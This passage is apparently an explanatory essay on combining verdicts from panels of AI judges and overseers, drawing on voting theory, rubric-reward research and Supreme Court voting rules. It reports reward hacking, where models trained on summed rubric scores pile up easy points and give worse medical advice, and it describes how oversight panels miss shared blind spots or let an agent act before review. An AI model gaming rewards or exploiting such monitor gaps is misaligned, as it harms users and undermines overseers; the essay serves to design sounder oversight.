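Those ratios apply to error rates, but a developer usually cares about the number of errors. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 emails, of which 900 are good and 100 break one of the two conditions. Issue voting blocks about 177 good emails and sends 9 bad ones. Outcome voting blocks 266 good emails and sends 7 bad ones. Outcome voting therefore blocks almost 90 more good emails to stop two or three more bad ones, which is worthwhile only if sending a bad email does more than 36 times as much harm as blocking a good one. This may well be true if the bad emails leak trade secrets and a person can release a blocked email in a few seconds, but it probably isn't true of scheduling notes.

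But outcome voting is less cautious than issue voting when either of two grounds is enough for approval. Suppose an agent may spend money if a manager has approved the purchase or the amount is under $50. As in *Tidewater*, judges can approve for different reasons, so the pattern in the table reverses. If neither ground holds, issue voting correctly refuses 80.3 percent of the time and outcome voting 70.5 percent. If exactly one holds, issue voting correctly approves 90.7 percent of the time and outcome voting 93.1 percent. A developer who adopted outcome voting everywhere for safety would get the more permissive method for every policy of this kind.

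### Right results for the wrong reasons

Bovens and Rabinowicz use the example of a university department voting on tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. Suppose a candidate is an excellent researcher and a poor teacher. A professor who believes the reverse will correctly vote no, despite being wrong about both the research and the teaching.

They therefore distinguish between reaching the right result and reaching it for the right reasons. Under issue voting, the result is reached for the right reasons when a majority is right about each condition. The three judges above have an 80.3 percent chance of this, whatever the facts are. Under outcome voting, a majority of the judges must each be right about both conditions, and the chance is 70.5 percent. Issue voting can never do worse by this standard, because if most judges are right about both conditions, then most are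 right about each.

In a case with one failed condition, outcome voting is right 93.1 percent of the time, but that includes nearly 23 percentage points in which most of the judges got at least one condition wrong. Under issue voting, the figure is about 10 points.

If the panel only has to stop a payment, it doesn't matter whether it does so for the right reason. But an agent may receive the panel's reasons and try again. Suppose the panel blocks an email as unauthorized when the actual problem is a confidential attachment. The agent gets the manager's approval and resends the email with the attachment still on it. Developers who train a model on a panel's verdicts have a similar problem, because the model may learn to fix the wrong thing.

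Outcome voting also hides whether the members considered the conditions at all. Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest that some professors might care only about research. Issue voting would make them answer the teaching question too, but Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how much accuracy this would add. A judge model that blocks every email with an attachment would be just as hard to detect from its final votes.

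### When mistakes come together

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but on real panels they aren't. Different judges can make the same mistake, and a judge who gets one question wrong may be more likely to get another wrong. These two kinds of dependence have different effects.

A simple model is enough to account for mistakes that judges share. Suppose all three judges give identical answers in 39 percent of cases and err independently in the rest, which produces roughly the correlation that Kohli measured between judge models on the MNLI dataset. If both conditions hold, issue voting is then right 73.9 percent of the time and outcome voting 67.9 percent. If one fails, issue voting is right 88.1 percent of the time and outcome voting 89.6 percent. Both methods are less accurate than with fully independent judges, but the gaps between them shrink in the same proportion,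 so the 4 to 1 ratio doesn't change. Three exact copies of one judge would always vote alike, so the choice of method would make no difference.

Dependence between questions can reverse the ranking. Alabert and Farré show how to include it by specifying how accurate a judge is on the second question after getting the first right or wrong. Suppose some judges read the whole file and others skim it. Each is still right 80 percent of the time on each question, but is right on the second 90 percent of the time after a correct first answer and only 40 percent after a wrong one. If both conditions hold, issue voting is right 83.6 percent of the time and outcome voting 80.9 percent. If one fails, issue voting is right 94.0 percent of the time and outcome voting 98.2 percent. Outcome voting now loses about three points in the first situation and gains about four in the second, so it is better overall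 even when the two are weighted equally. Alabert and Farré's general result therefore needs their assumption that the questions are independent.

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, allow almost any pattern of agreement among the judges' underlying views and add independent noise to each vote. They prove that, as a panel grows, the worst-case chance of a paradox can behave in only four ways: it is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks inversely with the square root of the panel's size (so four times as many judges halve it), or doesn't vanish. This covers cases that List had left open. The result is less useful to someone with three judges, who would learn more by running them on a few hundred cases with known answers and counting the votes by both methods.

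### Combining criteria and combining judges

Rubric grading raises the same problem, but a rubric may have ten or twenty criteria instead of two conditions. When several judge models grade an answer with a rubric, their verdicts form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each criterion. Combining the verdicts in a row gives one judge's score for the whole answer, while combining those in a column gives the panel's verdict on one criterion. Most experiments on rubric grading use a single judge, so they involve only one row and can't show how a panel should vote.

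Existing benchmarks combine the grid in different orders. The Microsoft benchmark of office software takes a majority vote on each claim and then counts the claims, which is close to issue voting. *DLawBench* takes the median of the judges' scores for the whole piece of work, which is closer to outcome voting.

The order in which scores are combined, by overseer or by condition, doesn't matter if every step is an average. Suppose three overseers each give the agent's email one point for each condition they think it meets. Their totals are 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.33. Two-thirds of the overseers accept each of the two conditions, so adding the averages for each condition also gives 1.33. The order starts to matter once a step uses a cutoff or a median. A majority vote on each condition gives the email 2 points out of 2, while the median of the three totals is 1. A developer who wants to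 rank answers by quality can therefore avoid the paradox by averaging, but deciding whether to send an email requires a cutoff.

### Reading one criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A judge model can grade each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one. Some researchers recommend separate requests to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both methods with three judge models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Each model judged about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human ratings. Both methods produced a separate verdict for each criterion, so the experiment did not test whether a judge should give one overall verdict instead.

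| Judge model | Change in accuracy from reading the whole rubric | Same, without the essay dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |

The gains for Luna and Gemini come from ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. Without ELLIPSE, all three differences are small enough to be noise. When the judge models graded ELLIPSE one criterion at a time, they matched the human rating on only 14 to 30 percent of its pairs.

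Although accuracy was similar, switching to the whole rubric changed 24 percent of Luna's verdicts, 12 percent of Gemini's and 23 percent of DeepSeek's. Some of that is ordinary instability, since repeating an identical whole-rubric request on a sample of the texts changed 14, 7 and 12 percent of verdicts, respectively. The two versions also ran eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for part of the rest. A developer who switches methods should still expect many individual grades to change, even if the average barely does.

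Reading the whole rubric is therefore a reasonable default for a single judge. It cost a little over half as much for Luna and Gemini and saved less for DeepSeek. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a panel by taking the median verdict of the three judges. Reading the whole rubric didn't improve the panel, which was not clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any dataset, whichever way the judges read the rubric.

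### Adding up points or giving one overall score

Whether a judge should give one overall verdict matters most in training, where a model learns to produce whatever earns a high score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning a rubric into a training reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion yes or no, and software adds up the points using fixed weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

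Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret and control, but sometimes brittle and hard to tune.

One of their own rubrics shows how adding up points can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the safe answer is to start with about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, worth 5.3 points in total. According to the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. Yet an answer that does everything except state the safe dose earns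 4.3 points, or 81 percent, while one that gives the dose but skips the three important explanations earns 60 percent.

The comparison doesn't show that the sum caused the difference, because the two methods also differ in the number of requests, the scale, and who sets the weights. The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, both provided the training rewards and graded the final medical answers, which could favor whichever method better fits its grading tendencies.

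A newer experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how the verdicts combine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of detailed rubric points an answer earns. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

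This happens because a summed score gives easy points the same credit as hard ones of equal weight. A correct decision about urgency may add no more to the score than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. The researchers saw this incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it.

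Replacing the sum recovered some of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria, so that each group counted only if everything in it held, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 percent, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' result. Shortening the answers by 42 percent recovered almost nothing, so length alone wasn't the problem. No version restored appropriateness to its level before training. The grader was a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), not a physician. Two judge models that compared answers without any rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue, so the damage depends on the subject.

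These experiments are evidence against letting one criterion make up for another, as a weighted sum does. They provide little evidence about whether a panel should vote on criteria separately, so they don't contradict the voting results, where answering each question separately usually did better than voting on the whole. Issue voting on the agent's email still requires both conditions, so no amount of authorization makes up for a leaked forecast.

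### Criteria that no other points can replace

The simplest fix is to require an answer to pass the essential criteria before the other criteria can affect its score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this by setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a softer version called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the criteria in that group, and each group has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, with coverage at 35.0. Points still add up across groups, so an answer can fail one stage and still earn reward from the others.

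*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam scoring. The method estimates an answer's overall quality from the pattern of verdicts, allowing for how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good answers from weak ones. Across four test sets, it scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method. But it assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is often untrue of a safety requirement, since an otherwise excellent answer can contain one dangerous instruction.

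*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a plain count of yes-or-no verdicts leaves many answers tied, and ties provide no training signal. Using the judge's finer scores breaks ties but distorts the rubric's weights. If a judge typically gives 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion and 0.6 or 0.4 on another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the total as meeting the second, even though the rubric weights them equally.

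When a rubric uses gates, the panel's voting method again affects the result, and it matters more as the list of essential criteria grows. Suppose an answer meets all ten of its essential criteria, and three judges who err independently are each right 80 percent of the time on each criterion. The panel passes the answer 33 percent of the time if it takes a majority vote on each criterion, but only 3 percent of the time if each judge applies the gate alone and the panel takes a majority of their verdicts. With judges who are right 95 percent of the time, those rates rise to 93 and 65 percent. List's dividing line for outcome voting also rises with the number of conditions, from 71 percent for two to 93 percent for ten. A developer who uses gates should therefore keep the essential list short and have the panel vote on each criterion before applying the gate, unless a wrong pass is so harmful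 that rejecting many good answers is acceptable.

If the full grid of verdicts is saved, software can compare these designs by recomputing the result under a sum, a gate or either voting method, without new requests. Only an overall rating needs a separate run. If the scores will serve as a training reward, the comparison should include answers from a model trained on them, because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the harm appeared on criteria outside the training rubric while the usual score rose.

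## Setting the number of votes needed

Most of the panels discussed so far decide by majority, but a panel can also require fewer votes or more. The Supreme Court needs five votes out of nine to decide most cases but only four to accept one for review. The Congressional Research Service notes that this "rule of four" does not appear in the Constitution, federal statutes or the Court's published rules. A single justice can extend a filing deadline or grant a stay, an order that pauses a lower court's ruling during an appeal. If one justice denies a stay, the applicant can ask another, though the Court discourages this. A justice can also refer the request to all nine.

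These numbers roughly reflect how serious a mistake would be. If four justices accept a case that didn't deserve review, the Court loses some time, but if the Court turns away a case that did, a legal error may stand for years. A stay is temporary, and waiting for nine people to vote on it could defeat its purpose. A final decision can change the law for everyone, so it needs the most votes.

### When there aren't enough votes

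A panel also needs a rule for what happens when a vote falls short. A four-to-four split at the Supreme Court sets no precedent but leaves the lower court's ruling standing. So when eight justices vote, the party that won in the lower court needs only four votes, while the other party needs five. With ten justices, a reversal would take six votes, and the Congressional Research Service expects that more cases would depend on how the lower court ruled.

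North Dakota's constitution requires four of the five state Supreme Court justices to strike down a law, which is unusual among states (Steurer, 2025, *North Dakota Supreme Court supermajority rule rare among states*). In November 2025, three justices found the state's abortion ban unconstitutionally vague, one vote too few. A trial judge had already struck down the ban, but the failed vote automatically reversed that ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *North Dakota's Abortion Ban Survives Trip to State's Top Court* (2025). If North Dakota had followed the federal rule for ties and left the lower ruling in place, the ban would have remained struck down.

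The default matters for an AI panel whenever an overseer fails to answer. Suppose three overseers review a payment, and one approves it, one objects and one crashes. The payment stops if the rule requires two approvals, but goes through if the rule requires two objections to stop it. The two rules always give the same result when all three overseers vote, so a developer could easily pick one without noticing the difference.

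### Thresholds that work against each other

It takes four justices to accept a case but five to stay an execution. Verdict's *Justice Breyer Uses Trans Restroom Case to Revive "Courtesy Fifth Vote"* (2016) describes how a state can execute a prisoner after the Court has agreed to hear his case but before it decides it, because no fifth justice votes for a stay.

Justices have sometimes closed this gap with a "courtesy fifth" vote, in which a justice who would otherwise refuse a stay supplies the missing vote. SCOTUSblog's *Roberts provides "courtesy fifth" to stay Alabama execution* (2016) reports that Chief Justice Roberts did this for an Alabama prisoner in November 2016. But no justice has to do this. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Lethal Gap* (2015) discusses the case of Charles Warner, whom Oklahoma executed in January 2015 under a lethal-injection protocol that the Court agreed to review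 later that month. The New York Times counted at least four executions that went ahead in a matter of months over the objections of four justices.

The Court used to grant stays of execution on four votes but had stopped by 1990, according to ABA Journal's *Stay of Execution Voting a Haunting Issue*. Congress hasn't passed any of the proposals to restore the four-vote rule.

An AI panel can have the same fault. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files, and two of five overseers can ask a person to review the deletion, but it takes three to pause it. The agent may have deleted the files by the time the person looks. Pausing an action should never need more votes than asking for its review.

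### One, two or three flags

Suppose three independent overseers each catch 80 percent of violations and wrongly flag 10 percent of acceptable outputs. If one flag blocks an output, a violation gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the panel also blocks 27.1 percent of acceptable outputs, because all three overseers pass an acceptable output only 72.9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

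The last two columns of the table assume 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are violations.

| Flags needed to block | Violations caught | Acceptable outputs blocked | Violations missed, out of 100 | Acceptable outputs blocked, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2% | 27.1% | 1 | 2,683 |
| Two | 89.6% | 2.8% | 10 | 277 |
| Three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 49 | 10 |

Requiring one flag instead of two catches about 10 more violations but blocks about 2,400 more acceptable outputs. That is worthwhile only if missing a violation is more than 250 times as bad as blocking an acceptable output. Requiring two flags instead of three catches 38 more violations and blocks 267 more acceptable outputs, which is worthwhile if a missed violation is more than about 7 times as bad. Requiring a majority of two is therefore the best of the three rules when a missed violation is between 7 and 250 times as bad as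 a blocked acceptable output.

More generally, a panel should block an output with a given number of flags if

v × a × M > (1 − v) × b × F

Here v is the share of outputs that are violations, and M and F are the losses from a missed violation and a false alarm. The value a is the chance that exactly this many overseers flag a violation, and b is the chance that exactly this many flag an acceptable output. For one flag, a is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096, and b is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243.

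Since b is larger than a, the two overseers who saw nothing wrong outweigh the one who did, so a lone flag is evidence that the output is acceptable. In this example, the chance of a violation falls from 1 percent before the vote to 0.4 percent after it. Blocking on one flag can still make sense if a violation would be disastrous, but people who check those flags will usually find nothing wrong.

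The right threshold also depends on how common violations are. If one output in ten is a violation, one flag is enough when a miss is at least 23 times as bad as a false alarm. A panel that screens messages from an agent already under suspicion should need fewer flags than one that screens routine traffic, even if the overseers and the harm from each kind of error are the same.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

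These figures assume that the overseers err independently. Suppose instead that all three give the same answer in 39 percent of cases and vote independently in the rest, as in the earlier model of shared mistakes.

| Flags needed to block | Violations caught | Acceptable outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 91.7% | 20.4% |
| Two | 85.9% | 5.6% |
| Three | 62.4% | 4.0% |

All three rules now perform more like a single overseer, who catches 80 percent of violations and has a 10 percent false alarm rate. Performance worsens most where each rule looked strongest. When one flag is enough, the panel misses 8.3 percent of violations instead of 0.8 percent. When three are needed, the false alarm rate rises from 0.1 percent to 4.0 percent.

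As with the choice between issue voting and outcome voting, the break-even ratios (here 7 and 250) don't change, but only because this model has the overseers copy one another equally often on violations and on acceptable outputs. Real overseers may readily agree that good work is good but all miss the same kind of violation, and no threshold would catch those violations.

### Fourteen judges who approved almost everything

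*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found blind spots of this kind. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People checked all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid.

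Most of the judges approved more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5 percent, but it also approved the least valid feedback, 83.8 percent. All 14 judges missed 26 percent of the invalid items. If they had been independent and each had caught a fifth of those items, all 14 would have missed only about 4 percent. (These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may be less generous.)

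Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They compared methods by the largest error each made across the six models that people had checked. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points and a majority vote by 14.8.

Much of the majority's error came from missing votes. About 9.7 percent of verdicts were unusable, often because a judge had formatted them incorrectly. Feedback needed eight approvals out of 14 to count as valid, so a missing vote had the same effect as a vote against it. After software repaired most of these verdicts, the majority's largest error fell to 4.8 points.

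The panel did better with a minority veto, rejecting any piece of feedback that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid. The largest error was 2.8 points after the repairs, and missing votes made little difference because only actual objections counted. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number, so a developer can't simply copy it for another panel.

The veto judges individual items less well than its error of 2.8 points suggests. It caught 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2 percent for the majority, and approved 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. Given 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would reject about 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones. It would still estimate the share of valid feedback at 93.5 percent, close to the true 92.5 percent, because the 42 valid pieces it rejected would nearly offset the 52 invalid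 ones it approved. The veto is therefore accurate enough to rate a model, but not to decide which pieces of feedback a student should see.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the votes

Jain and colleagues' most accurate method doesn't change the threshold at all. It starts from the fact that a judge's approvals include both good outputs and bad ones that the judge failed to catch:

share approved = g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

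Here g is the true share of good outputs, s is the share of good outputs that the judge approves, and c is the share of bad outputs that the judge catches. Suppose a judge approves 95 percent of a model's outputs, and human checks have shown that s is 0.97 and c is 0.25. Then 0.95 = 0.97g + 0.75(1 − g), so g is about 0.91.

With a judge this generous, small errors in s or c change g a lot. If s is really 0.98, g falls to 0.87. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all 14 judges and 14 models at once, and used the human labels to keep the estimates realistic.

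Without any human labels, this method was off by 15.8 points, worse than a majority vote. With labels for one model's feedback, it did as well as the best veto, which was off by 2.8 points, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. That advantage over the veto is probably smaller than it looks, because 1.2 appears to be an average over six tests, each predicting the one model left out of the fitting, while 2.8 is the worst of six errors. The method also assumes that a judge is equally good at catching every model's mistakes, and it doesn't identify which outputs are bad, so it can't be used to block them.

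### Looking at who agreed with whom

Counting votes against a threshold ignores which judges cast them. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use this information too. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each judge j a number h for how readily it votes yes, and each pair of judges j and k a number W for how strongly they tend to vote yes together:

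chance of a set of votes ∝ exp(sum of hⱼ for each yes vote + sum of Wⱼₖ for each pair of yes votes)

The h values depend on whether the right answer is yes or no. If the W values are the same in both cases, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that account for the correlations. If the W values differ too, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agreed.

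In an extreme case, each judge alone is no more accurate than a coin flip, but the judges nearly all vote the same way, rightly or wrongly, when the correct answer is yes, and split more evenly when it is no. A method that treats the votes as independent cannot extract any information from them. However, a lopsided vote in either direction points to yes, and on a large panel this test is almost always right.

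Balasubramanian and colleagues also give an example with three judges, in which the first votes no and the other two vote yes. A calculation that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes the judges err independently gives a 97 percent probability that the answer is yes. The correct calculation gives a 96 percent probability that the answer is no, because this combination of votes is 25 times as common when the answer is no. The panel is unusual because two of its judges usually vote the wrong way, but it proves that accurate error rates for each judge aren't always enough to interpret their votes correctly.

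They then tested the method with six judge models on three real tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question, whether an online comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same W | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

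These gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote are much larger than those Kohli got from reweighting judges on the natural-language tests. The tasks and judges were different, and the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which often beat the whole panel in Kohli's tests. Still, the result suggests that correlated votes contain usable information that simple weights miss.

The method learns from votes without human labels, but it needs many votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The method also needs enough judges. Its fullest version has 43 unknowns with six judges and 13 with three. Three judges can produce only eight combinations of yes and no, whose frequencies give seven independent values, too few to determine 13 unknowns.

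An easier option for a developer with three judges and some labeled items is to count how often each of the eight combinations of votes coincided with a violation. The counts would show, for example, whether a flag from the second judge alone deserves more attention than a joint flag from the other two. Rare combinations will need more labeled items before their counts are reliable.

### When one score is badly wrong

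A panel that gives scores instead of votes needs no vote threshold, but it still has to combine its scores into one. If three judges score an answer 4, 4 and 0 out of 4, the average is 2.7 and the median is 4. The median is the better summary if a software fault caused the zero, but it may be the worse one if only the third judge noticed a dangerous instruction.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies the first possibility. It proves that if nothing limits how wrong a faulty judge's scores can be, one such judge can move the average by any amount, however many good judges there are. It proposes using the geometric median instead. When judges score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and accuracy, each judge's scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With only one quality, it is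 the ordinary median.

Acharya and colleagues took scores from panels of three judge models and replaced some of them with faulty ones. When the faulty scores were far out of range, the average's typical error reached about 4,951 points in the worst case, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. But the real scale ran from 0 to 4, so a simple range check would have removed these scores first.

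The more useful test kept the faulty scores within the scale but set each quality at random to the highest or lowest value. When 30 percent of the scores were corrupted this way, one panel's typical error was 1.18 points using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the average. An ordinary median for each quality did about as well as the geometric median on the other kinds of fault, but not on this one.

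Acharya and colleagues found that judges produced unreadable outputs, which the software recorded as zeros, in 0.6 percent of cases on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33 percent of the second benchmark. But when they deliberately injected zeros, the two methods differed by at most about 0.3 points. It would be better to mark an unreadable output as missing and ask the judge again.

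On uncorrupted panels, the geometric median raised the typical error only slightly, by 0.9 percent in the median case and 6.4 percent at most. An average is slightly better when the judges' errors are small and equally likely in either direction. Neither method helps when two of three judges have the same fault, and the judges' scores in this study were fairly strongly correlated, at 0.49 to 0.71.

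### Exaggeration and generous scores

An average also rewards exaggeration. Suppose three overseers would honestly score an answer 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, for an average of 6.3. If the third reports 10 instead, the average rises to 7, closer to the 8 that this overseer wanted. The median is 6 either way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that, on a single question, nobody can pull the median towards their own view by misreporting it. This protection matters most for human overseers with a stake in the result. But a judge model that inflates scores for its maker's products would raise an average in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

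The same protection applies to any fixed position in the ranking, such as the second-lowest score out of five. The minority veto is one such rule. If "invalid" counts as 0 and "valid" as 1, a veto by four judges out of 14 means taking the fourth-lowest score. Dietrich and List note that such rules can beat the median when the judges lean in one direction, if the position is chosen to offset the lean. A developer whose judges are all too generous might use the second-lowest score, after checking on labeled examples that it is more accurate than the median.

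### Medians that contradict one another

The median also has a problem when a panel scores several linked quantities. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP. All three agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
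| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians aren't. Multiplying the first two medians gives 2,756 billion, while the third median is 2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, since 103,000 times 30 million is 3,090 billion, which doesn't match the average of the third figure. A panel that scores the chance of a data leak, the damage it would do and the expected loss could contradict itself in the same way.

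This is the doctrinal paradox with numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List prove that no method avoids it while meeting six conditions that all sound reasonable. One is that the panel's figure for each quantity depends only on the members' figures for that quantity. They suggest dropping this condition, much as issue voting does. The panel takes the median of its members' figures for each basic quantity and calculates the rest from them, which here gives a GDP of 2,756 billion.

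The answer then depends on which quantities the panel treats as basic. If it starts from GDP and the number of workers, output per worker is about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000. The choice is easier for the data leak, where the chance of a leak and the damage it would do are the natural starting points, than for an economy, where all the quantities affect one another.

The repair also brings back the incentive to misreport. Expert 1 believes that GDP will be 2,900 billion and expects the panel to forecast 2,756 billion. By claiming to expect 27 million workers instead of 25 million, Expert 1 raises the median to 27 million and the panel's GDP forecast to 2,862 billion. Expert 1 has to know roughly what the others reported to get this right, since claiming 35 million would overshoot badly. Collecting the scores privately makes this kind of misreporting much harder.

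## When a majority agrees on the result but not on the reasons

A panel can settle a case by counting votes, but whoever decides the next case also needs to know why the majority voted as it did. Sometimes the majority had no shared reason. The leading opinion on the winning side is then a plurality opinion, one that no majority of the court joined, and lower courts have to work out what rule, if any, the decision gives them. A model that learns from a panel's verdicts is in much the same position as those lower courts.

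### Six votes against the tariffs

Only one of the two arguments in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) had majority support. A 1977 statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president "regulate" the importation of foreign property during a declared emergency. President Trump used it to impose duties of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The government collected more than $200 billion from these duties, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*. In February 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the statute did not authorize them.

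All six accepted an argument about the statute's wording. The statute lists nine things a president may do, such as block or prohibit imports, and doesn't mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.

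Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic and political importance. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him. Justice Kagan, writing for herself and Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary tools for reading a statute were enough. Roberts had divided his opinion into parts, so these three could join some and not others.

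| Part of Roberts's opinion | Main point | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II-A-1 | Background, and Congress's sole power to tax | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| II-A-2 | The president needs clear authorization under the major questions doctrine | Yes | No | 3 |
| II-B | The power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs | Yes | Yes | 6 |
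| III | Summary, again demanding clear authorization | Yes | No | 3 |

Lower courts must follow the majority holding in Part II-B, but Part II-A-2 is not binding. A hurried reader could easily get this wrong, because Roberts writes "we hold" in Part III, which has only three votes.

The major questions doctrine remains valid because majorities applied it in earlier cases. Roberts's group argued that it has no exception for tariffs that affect foreign affairs, the three dissenters thought it did not apply in foreign affairs, and Kagan's group had no need to decide. Lower courts therefore cannot tell from this case whether the doctrine applies to such tariffs, although people are already challenging new tariffs that the president has imposed under other statutes.

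Even the three justices who joined Part II-A-2 disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must clearly authorize any major power it gives away, while Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context. Gorsuch also argued that Kagan's group had in effect applied the doctrine by joining Part II-B. Kagan replied in a footnote that he seemed to want converts and that she was not one.

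*Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Sarinsky, Notice & Comment) looks for more guidance by counting votes across the separate opinions. By this count, at least five justices think that the doctrine helps to find a statute's best meaning and does not demand extra clarity. At least five also think that it applies, "if at all", only to powers that are new, transformative and of great importance. The words "if at all" are needed because the second count includes Kagan's group, who did not use the doctrine. The tally is a reasonable way to predict the Court's next decision, but these justices never agreed on a statement that a lower court would have to follow.

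### The narrowest grounds

The rule for decisions without a majority opinion comes from *Marks et al. v. United States*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. The defendants had shipped sexual materials before June 1973, when the Court broadened the legal definition of obscenity. They wanted the jury to use the earlier, more lenient test from *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966). An appeals court refused, apparently reasoning that the test had never been law because no more than three justices had ever supported it at one time.

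The Supreme Court disagreed and reversed the convictions. It explained that when no single rationale has five votes, lower courts may take the holding to be the position of the justices who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds". It also stressed that people need fair warning of what the criminal law forbids.

*Memoirs* was about an erotic novel usually known as *Fanny Hill*. Six justices voted to overturn a ruling that it was obscene, but they had three different views of the law:

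- Three justices thought that a work loses protection only if its dominant theme appeals to a prurient interest in sex, it is patently offensive, and it is "utterly without redeeming social value".
- Justices Black and Douglas thought that the government could not suppress obscenity at all.
- Justice Stewart thought that it could suppress only hard-core pornography.

Black and Douglas would protect every book, so any book that the first three justices would protect has at least five votes, however Stewart votes. A book that fails the three justices' test has at most three votes, from Black, Douglas and perhaps Stewart, assuming that the dissenters would not protect it either. The test therefore predicts how the Court would vote on any book, which is a good reason to treat it as the law even though six of the nine justices did not adopt it.

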